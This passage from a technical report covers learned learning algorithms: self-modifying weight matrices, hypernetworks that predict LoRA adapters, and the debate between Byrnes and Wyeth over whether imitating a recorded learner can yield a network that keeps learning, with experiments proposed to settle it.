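Fast weights leave the procedure for writing fixed, because the slow weights never change in use. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, removed this division. A single matrix W produces the output, the key, the query and the learning rate, and the resulting update changes all of W:

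y_t, k_t, q_t, β_t = W_{t−1}φ(x_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} + σ(β_t)(W_{t−1}φ(q_t) − W_{t−1}φ(k_t)) ⊗ φ(k_t).

Here φ is a softmax and σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. Training sets only the starting matrix W_0. Every later change to the matrix also affects how the network makes the next one. The network's keys can depend on what it has already learned, as a policy-gradient step requires.

The self-modifying network had a modest measured advantage over ordinary fast weights. The two designs performed about equally well at learning to classify images from a few labelled examples. In another test, the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The self-modifying network then labelled 53.3 per cent of the photographs correctly, against 50.4 per cent for ordinary fast weights.

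A network of this kind can still overwrite what it learned earlier. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, gave it labelled images from task A and then from task B, with five classes per task and 15 examples per class. With ordinary training, the network could learn B only at the expense of A, and its accuracy on A fell to about 20 per cent, which is chance. They therefore trained it to minimise

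−[log p(A′ | A) + log p(B′ | A, B) + log p(A′ | A, B)],

where A′ and B′ are the correct labels of new images from the two tasks. The last term rewards the network for still knowing A after it has learned B. This worked on unfamiliar datasets too. After learning five handwritten digits and then five classes of photographs, the network labelled 81.5 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 43.7 per cent without the last term.

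The main benchmark was Split-MNIST, which presents the ten digits as five tasks of two digits each. In the easier version, all five tasks share the same two outputs, and in the harder version, each digit has its own output. None of the methods may store old images for further training.

| Method | Two shared outputs | Ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9% | 19.8% |
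| OML, tuned | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| GeMCL | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Self-modifying network, fine-tuned on five-task sequences | 84.5% | 84.3% |

With ten outputs, plain gradient descent scored about 20 per cent, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the last pair of digits, so it had forgotten nearly everything else. Elastic weight consolidation, a hand-designed method that protects important weights, did no better on this test. OML and GeMCL are earlier methods that also use meta-learning.

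Irie and colleagues fine-tuned the network on handwritten characters but used held-out MNIST digits to choose which version to test, which helped the result. A version chosen using CIFAR-10 photographs scored about 75 per cent on the easier digit task. The version chosen using digits scored only 55.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

Accuracy fell steadily as the number of tasks grew. On pairs of handwritten characters, it was 92.3 per cent with five tasks, the number used in training, but 82.0 per cent with ten and 67.6 per cent with twenty. More data per task could also reduce accuracy. On the harder Split-MNIST task, a version trained with five examples per class fell from 74.6 to 65.5 per cent when given 15 per class. A conventional learning algorithm usually benefits from extra examples, so the network had learned a procedure suited to a particular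 length of experience.

Irie and colleagues also placed the self-modifying layers on top of a large pretrained vision network. This system reached 68.3 and 61.5 per cent accuracy on simplified versions of two harder benchmarks, while leading methods that adapt pretrained models score above 80 per cent on the full versions. The researchers think the method needs far more varied training, but note that tasks with many classes would require very long training sequences.

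All these tasks supply the correct label for every example, which a reinforcement learner never gets. The algorithm distillation loss also has no term for earlier tasks, so an RL student learns to preserve old knowledge only if its training histories return to an old task after a new one. If the teacher had forgotten that task in the meantime, the student would learn to forget it too.

### Predicting the result of training

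Another way to avoid long histories is to skip the learning process and predict the weights it would produce. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, did this for language models that have to absorb a document. The usual method, context distillation, trains a model without the document to imitate its own answers with the document in view. This takes many gradient steps for each document. Doc-to-LoRA replaces them with a hypernetwork H, which reads the document c once and outputs a LoRA adapter, a compact low-rank change to the model's weights θ. Across millions of documents, H trains to minimise

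KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x)),

the mismatch between the answers y that the original model gives to a question x with the document and those the changed model gives without it.

On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, the changed model reached 82.5 per cent of the original model's score with the text in its prompt. The hypernetwork took less than a second. In a test on 100 samples, context distillation with 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per document and reached 65.0 per cent, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6 per cent. Distillation on the actual test question reached 98.8 per cent, but in practice nobody knows that question in advance.

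The hypernetwork also handled longer texts than it had trained on. In one test, it had to store a number hidden in irrelevant text. The training texts had at most 256 tokens (word fragments), but recall stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens. The hypernetwork handles long texts by splitting them into chunks, computing an adapter for each and joining the adapters. This works well when one chunk contains the answer. In a learning history, however, what an agent should learn from a late episode depends on what it learned from the earlier ones.

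In one test, Doc-to-LoRA harmed the model while context distillation, the procedure it replaces, did not. Charakorn and colleagues gave both methods a short text unrelated to the SQuAD questions. The original model scored 0.201 without the relevant passages. It scored 0.211 after context distillation, which uses gradient descent on generated questions, but only 0.096 after Doc-to-LoRA. They attribute the drop to the hypernetwork's training, where every question concerned the document, so that it produces changes suited to questions about the document.

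*Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach at a larger scale, generating adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters. With only an adapter and the preceding tokens, the model correctly predicts the next token of an unseen document 84.9 per cent of the time, roughly 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter.

Cohen and Shapira (2026), in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, predict weight changes for whole tasks. They first used gradient descent to find an adapter for each of thousands of tasks. They then trained a second network, the meta-model, to produce an adapter from a description or a few examples of the task. The meta-model changes Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, and takes a few seconds to write each change.

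Cohen and Shapira tested the meta-model on 75 public benchmarks, giving it a one-paragraph description of each. Compared with putting the same paragraph in the prompt, the weight change raised the score on 59 benchmarks and lowered it on 8. The gain was statistically clear on 44 of the 59. When both methods received the same 16 labelled examples, the meta-model scored higher than an adapter trained by gradient descent on 24 benchmarks and lower on 14. Some of the benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training tasks, though Cohen and Shapira excluded the test items from training.

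The largest gain was on ComVE, where the model has to choose which of two sentences violates common sense. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 91.1 per cent. A one-paragraph description can hardly teach that much common sense, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Cohen and Shapira say that the meta-model identifies and corrects habits that get in the way, such as a preference for one answer option. Two of the benchmarks on which performance fell, NQ-open and WebQuestions, test factual knowledge, which correcting habits would not supply.

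More data also added little. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ComVE and OpenBookQA, a change based on 100 labelled examples scored within 3 points of one based on the description alone, and slightly lower on four of the six. This suggests that the meta-model mainly identifies the type of task and outputs a suitable change, much as a student in Dark Room may identify where the goal is.

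A single weight whose best value t varies between tasks illustrates the difference from a learning rule. A rule that moves the weight a tenth of the way towards t each time it gets feedback closes 99 per cent of the gap in 44 steps, whatever t is. A network trained to predict t from a description reaches t in one step. But if t was always between 0 and 1 in training and is now 5, the prediction may be far off. The network receives no feedback to correct it, so running it again on the same description gives the same answer.

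A learning rule takes its own last result as the next input, so it can continue for as long as feedback arrives. One-pass prediction, which *Latent Merger* (2026) describes as amortising the update procedure, does not feed its result back in this way. It is fast because of its training on a set of tasks, and like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it has no performance guarantee on tasks unlike those.

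Thinning the histories brings algorithm distillation somewhat closer to this kind of prediction, because the student has to predict the combined effect of many updates at once. If the experimenters kept only the first and last episodes, the student would see no intermediate learning and would have to predict the finished policy from the first attempt.

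## The argument that imitation cannot produce a continuing learner

Byrnes, who disputed the learning curves of Kirsch and colleagues, is a research fellow at Astera and a physicist by training. In a 2026 online post, he argued that imitation cannot in practice produce a network that keeps learning, even if its context window holds every step of its experience. A longer memory lets a student use more of its own experience, but he thinks memory is not the main obstacle.

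### The Breakout thought experiment

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean what DQN does when it learns an Atari game, what AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and what a human brain does over a lifetime. Each has a procedure for choosing the next action and at least one rule that permanently changes its parameters so that later actions are better. Such a learner can start from random weights, build on what it has already learned to reach expert level, and find strategies that nobody has shown it. Longer context windows and better note-taking help a system keep track of information, which Byrnes considers a different and smaller problem. He points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

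In Byrnes's thought experiment, a DQN agent starts from random weights and learns the game Breakout over a million steps. A transformer trains throughout to predict the agent's moves, then plays on its own with frozen weights. Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point where it played far better than the agent ever had in the training data. In this report's terms, he expects the transformer to fail tests 1 and 4 even on the task it trained on.

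Byrnes argues that training moves an imitator towards the best match among the functions it can compute. For a transformer, those functions are forward passes, single runs of an input through its layers. He sees no reason why any forward pass should reproduce a different network as that network changes its own weights millions of times. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it and actually change the weights. That means running the learning algorithm itself, so he no longer calls it imitation learning. His example uses DQN, but a policy-gradient teacher changes its weights just as often.

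Byrnes concedes that an ideal imitator, which could consider every possible program, would discover DQN's own program and go on improving as DQN does. He also concedes that frozen networks can reproduce a small number of weight updates, and that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its hidden state could in principle hold another learner's weights and carry out its updates. But he believes that training would never find such a network, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original learner.

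### Serial depth

One commenter replied that the limit comes from the transformer, not from imitation. Each layer of a transformer computes its vectors from the layer below, at the current and earlier steps, so nothing passes from a high layer at one step to a lower layer at a later step. A result can therefore go through only as many successive stages as the network has layers, however long the context is. If each layer performed one update, as in the construction for temporal-difference learning, the four-layer student of Laskin and colleagues could perform at most four updates per forward pass.

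This matters only if the updates have to happen one after another. UCB's counts are sums, which a computer can add up in any order. The same is true of any linear recurrence s_t = a_t s_{t−1} + b_t, because two steps combine into one step of the same form:

s_2 = (a_2 a_1)s_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2).

If neighbouring steps can be merged in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, a computer can finish 1,024 steps in ten rounds. The policy-gradient bandit learner's steps can't be merged this way. When arm 1 gives a reward, the learner's preference difference changes from d to d + 0.5/(1 + e^d). Applying this rule twice puts one exponential inside another, and every further step adds another level of nesting.

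*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by the number of rounds of simple parallel operations each type of network needs for an input of length n. Transformers need about log n rounds, and so does Mamba, whose gates depend on the input but not on the previous state. Linear recurrent networks in general need only slightly more. Nonlinear recurrent networks such as the LSTM probably need about (log n)², even at modest numerical precision. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. The results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures about computation. If they hold, a nonlinear recurrent network can solve some problems at any input length that a transformer or Mamba of fixed size cannot solve once the input is long enough.

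Merrill and colleagues tested this with a path-following task. The input is a list of arrows between numbered nodes, sorted by starting node, with at most one arrow leaving each node. The network has to decide whether the arrows lead from one given node to another. A recurrent network can solve this by remembering only the node it has reached so far. The networks trained on 70,000 graphs with up to 100 nodes, and all did well on new graphs of that size. On graphs with 101 to 300 nodes, the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet (which uses the delta rule) and RWKV-7 (the architecture of OmniRL) deteriorated substantially. On a second task, multiplying long series of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear network, and the transformer and Mamba did much worse.

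Path-following resembles policy-gradient learning in that the current state determines the effect of the next input. But the theorems concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, whereas a student needs only a good approximation over a limited run. A few layers may be able to approximate many small updates with a single large one, as students trained on thinned histories must. On Key-to-Door, the transformer outperformed the LSTM, so serial depth did not limit those students' performance.

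The commenter was therefore right that Byrnes's strongest reason applies to transformers and not to every imitator. His doubt about cost and training remains. Nonlinear recurrent networks are slow to train because a computer normally has to process the steps in order. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes attempts to avoid this by guessing all the states, then repeatedly correcting them together. It applies the idea to memories that a network updates by gradient descent. Once the gradients are fixed at their current guesses, the memory's weights follow a linear recurrence, which a computer can evaluate in parallel. For layers of width d, each gradient takes only d numbers per step, while the memory has about d².

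The number of weights needed to update a large state also depends on the architecture. A plain recurrent network with a billion state units would need 10¹⁸ connections among them, which supports Byrnes's argument. If the state is a square matrix with a billion entries, like the fast-weight memories described earlier, about 3 billion slow weights are enough to compute its keys, values and queries, so the overhead is no longer many orders of magnitude. However, such a memory performs one gradient step on a single layer, and copying a deep teacher would require backpropagation through several layers. None of the experiments described so far has trained a student of this size on recorded actions, so Byrnes's doubt about training stands.

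### Reasoning written out in text

A student that acts can partly get around the depth limit, because each action becomes part of its next input. A computation that reaches the top layer at one step can therefore continue from the bottom layer at the next. Each action passes on little information, at most 2.3 bits for a choice among five actions. This feedback may still explain how a four-layer transformer with a memory of only a few episodes could improve over hundreds of them, by building on its latest behaviour.

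Language models have a wider channel of this kind, because they write out their reasoning and read it back. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens, the last token can depend on up to 100,000 successive stages of computation. Several commenters thought this might be enough for continual learning. A model that has understood a new concept could write an explanation suited to its early layers, and later steps could build on it.

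Byrnes replied that written reasoning is only more context. He imagined a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, with a linear algebra textbook in its context window. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it would have only one forward pass per token to build that understanding. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbook. In his view, a human student who spends weeks on the book succeeds because learning changes the brain, with or without notes. He predicted that the model would fail, but acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

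His reply is too strong for small learners. A model that runs the bandit learner can write "d = 0.266" after an update. The next update requires only that number and the latest result, so the model can continue for any number of steps without repeating earlier work. Larger learners need longer notes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. For the small policy network described earlier, whose weights and optimiser averages come to 13,830 numbers, writing out the state at 16 bits per number takes about 13,000 tokens per update. A teacher with a million weights would need nearly a million tokens for the weights alone. Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, but it works for a large learner only if the model finds a much shorter description of what has been learned.

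Distillation also gives the student no examples of useful notes, because a learning history contains only observations, actions and rewards. The commenters suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such notes. This may well be true, but the ability to keep learning would then come from reward rather than imitation.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had earlier proposed a scheme that uses both text and weight changes. A language model would look two moves ahead in Go and write out about 200 positions, with an estimated value for each of the board's 361 points. At 722 tokens per position, this would take about 144,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of 200,000. The model would use the later positions to correct its first estimates, then train on the corrected estimates. Byrnes had no particular objection, since he was arguing only that some process has to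 update the weights.

### Language models and the mathematics of late 2026

In the first half of 2026, Byrnes also supported his view with remarks about the language models of the time. He thought they were good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. He said mathematicians seemed to agree that the models, despite their impressive achievements, had not yet come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

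On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a system running an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof was checked in Lean, a proof checker, and that human experts have gone through it.

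These results are evidence against the idea that language models can only recombine known mathematics in shallow ways. They also make it less plausible that a long chain of written reasoning soon stops being useful to the model that wrote it. But they do not settle whether a model can learn an entire field from its context, because the models were trained on the relevant mathematics. Nor does the number of solved problems settle Byrnes's point about concepts, since a proof of an open problem may or may not require a new conceptual framework. None of these systems was a frozen model trained to imitate a recorded learner, and their training included reinforcement learning, so their success is weak evidence about what imitation alone can do.

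Byrnes said he was not claiming in his post that language models are unintelligent or cannot reach superintelligence. But his view of them is hard to test. One commenter asked whether the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that do eight hours of programming work, which for a person involves some learning. Byrnes replied that the work involves no learning for a model that has read more code than a person could read in a century. This reply can explain almost any success, unless researchers know that the training data lacked the relevant concepts, as in his linear algebra experiment.

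### Choosing among learning algorithms

Cole Wyeth, who has debated the question with Byrnes at length, wants imitation to work because his plan for safe AI relies on systems that imitate people. He expects these to be safer than systems that pursue their own goals. Byrnes objects that people keep learning, so an imitation that cannot would be far less capable than the person. Adding a separate reinforcement learner to fix this could undo the safety benefit. For example, a Pac-Man agent that learned from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained to maximise its score.

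Wyeth answers that imitation can operate on the learning algorithm. The outer loop trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. The student also changes during use, either through real gradient updates that it has learned to perform or through a sufficiently rich internal state. He accepts that the designer must start with a good continual learning algorithm. Byrnes restates the idea as using imitation to search a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings for the settings that match the teacher. He agrees that this could work in principle.

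Suppose, for example, that the designer supplies the bandit learner's update rule and fits only the learning rate α and the baseline b to the teacher's recorded choices. If the fit gives α = 0.45 when the true value is 0.5, the copy learns 10 per cent more slowly. On average it will be at step 1,000 where the teacher was at step 900, and it will keep improving. An error in b affects only the noise. No choice of α and b can produce the gradual leak that stops an imperfect LSTM, so the copy passes test 1 however short the histories it was fitted to.

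Liang and Lai's attention block is a more demanding case. It learned an actor-critic update by imitation and matched its teacher even in long runs. In both cases, though, the designer had already decided what the learner stores and how that information is used, whereas the student in algorithm distillation has to learn this from actions and rewards.

Byrnes doubts that a search over learning algorithms can go much further. He says even ambitious searches in the literature cover only about 100 bits of possible variation, far less than the source code of a learning algorithm contains. He underestimates what researchers have done. The rule in Learned Policy Gradient is an LSTM with 256 units, which has 262,144 adjustable weights (4 × 256²) in its recurrent connections alone. But its designers built in the basic form of the policy gradient, and its outer loop maximised reward instead of imitating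 a teacher.

Part of the disagreement is about words. When a copied rule changes real weights, Byrnes says the system is running a learning algorithm and so is not doing imitation learning, while Wyeth says it learned by imitation to run that algorithm. The practical question is how much of the algorithm the designer has to supply before imitation can fill in the rest, and the experimental answers so far cover only very small learners.

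### One rule, many repetitions

The commenter who raised serial depth also pointed out that a reinforcement learner applies the same update rule repeatedly. A million updates are therefore no harder to describe than ten. A student trained on enough short histories might learn the rule itself and then apply it for many more updates than those histories contain.

Two experiments are encouraging because their networks kept working beyond the range they were trained on. In Merrill and colleagues' path-following experiment, a nonlinear recurrent network trained on graphs with up to 100 nodes followed paths almost perfectly on graphs three times as large. In the notebook experiment, an LSTM imitated UCB for twice its training horizon. But both tasks tolerate small errors. On a graph, the state is one of a limited set of nodes, so a small numerical error does no harm as long as the network can still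 tell which node it has reached. The path-following network also received the correct answer for each training graph, while a distilled student sees only sampled actions.

A policy-gradient learner's state varies continuously, so small errors in the rule can build up, and training on short histories does little to remove them. If arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 2 never does, the bandit student that loses 1 per cent of d at every step has a log loss only about 0.005 higher at step 50. The increase is about 0.031 at step 1,000, which 50-step histories never reach.

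The rule's simplicity helps, but training may still not find the rule. Many slightly different rules predict the first 50 steps almost equally well and diverge afterwards. Longer histories help, as do tasks that reveal the differences early, such as those with the reward schedules that ATLAS designs. Another possibility is to use an architecture that cannot express the flawed versions, which leads back to Wyeth's reply.

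### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes proposed a direct test of the dispute. Researchers would record a PPO teacher on one environment, cutting the histories off well before it converges, then train a student on them, freeze it, and let it run. The student's return should keep rising past the point where the data stops, much as the teacher's would have, if the student has copied PPO's learning rule, but level off there if it has copied only what PPO had found out by then.

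In an earlier exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes described a harder version. AlphaZero learns chess until it reaches a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level. A transformer trains on the full record of that improvement, and then has to reach 3,500 with its weights frozen. At that rating it would score about 99.7 per cent against the strongest player in its data. Byrnes felt very strongly that this would fail. Wyeth expected that future imitation methods could do it if the student had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

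Nobody appears to have published a run of either version. The nearest published result in the student's favour comes from Zisman and colleagues, whose students more than doubled the return of the best policy in their Dark Room data. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed on the unseen tasks, so the students were using their context. But those students could beat their noisy demonstrator just by acting less randomly, and a half-trained PPO agent needs to learn more than that to improve further. Zisman and colleagues also cite a theorem that, for ideal Bayesian predictors, the disadvantage of training on suboptimal data disappears as the number of tasks and the sequence length grow without limit. The theorem does not show how a real network would behave with a few thousand histories.

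A result from Ma and colleagues, however, supports Byrnes's prediction. Their PPO teacher stopped well short of the optimum on Key-to-Door, which makes the experiment similar to the one Byrnes proposed, and the distilled students did not surpass the teacher. The evidence is not conclusive, because PPO ran in 100 parallel copies and a student can hardly continue a learning rule when it never received most of the rule's inputs.

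A fair test would use a teacher with a single actor, so that the histories contain all the experience it learned from. It should also compare the student with a version of the teacher's last recorded policy that always takes its most likely action, to separate new learning from a loss of randomness. The run after the cut-off must also be long enough to show further improvement. On the bandit where arm 1 always gives a reward, a policy-gradient teacher's error rate falls only from about 2 to about 1 per cent between steps 50 and 100, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve.

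Key-to-Door allows an even clearer test. The experimenters could end every history after the teacher has learned to fetch the key but before it has learned to go to the door. A student that had copied the policy-gradient rule would occasionally reach the door by accident, receive the extra reward, and then go there more often. A student that had learned only how to find keys would not go there more often after such accidents.
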